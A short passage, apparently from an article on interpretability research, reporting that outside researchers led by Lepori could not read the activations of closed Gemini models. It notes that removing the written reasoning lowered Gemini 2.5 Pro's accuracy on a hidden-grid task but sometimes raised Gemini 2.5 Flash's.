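These measurements require access to the activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models. Lepori and colleagues could only ask the Gemini models to describe the hidden grid. When they removed the models' written reasoning, accuracy fell for Gemini 2.5 Pro but sometimes rose for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and without the activations they couldn't determine why.
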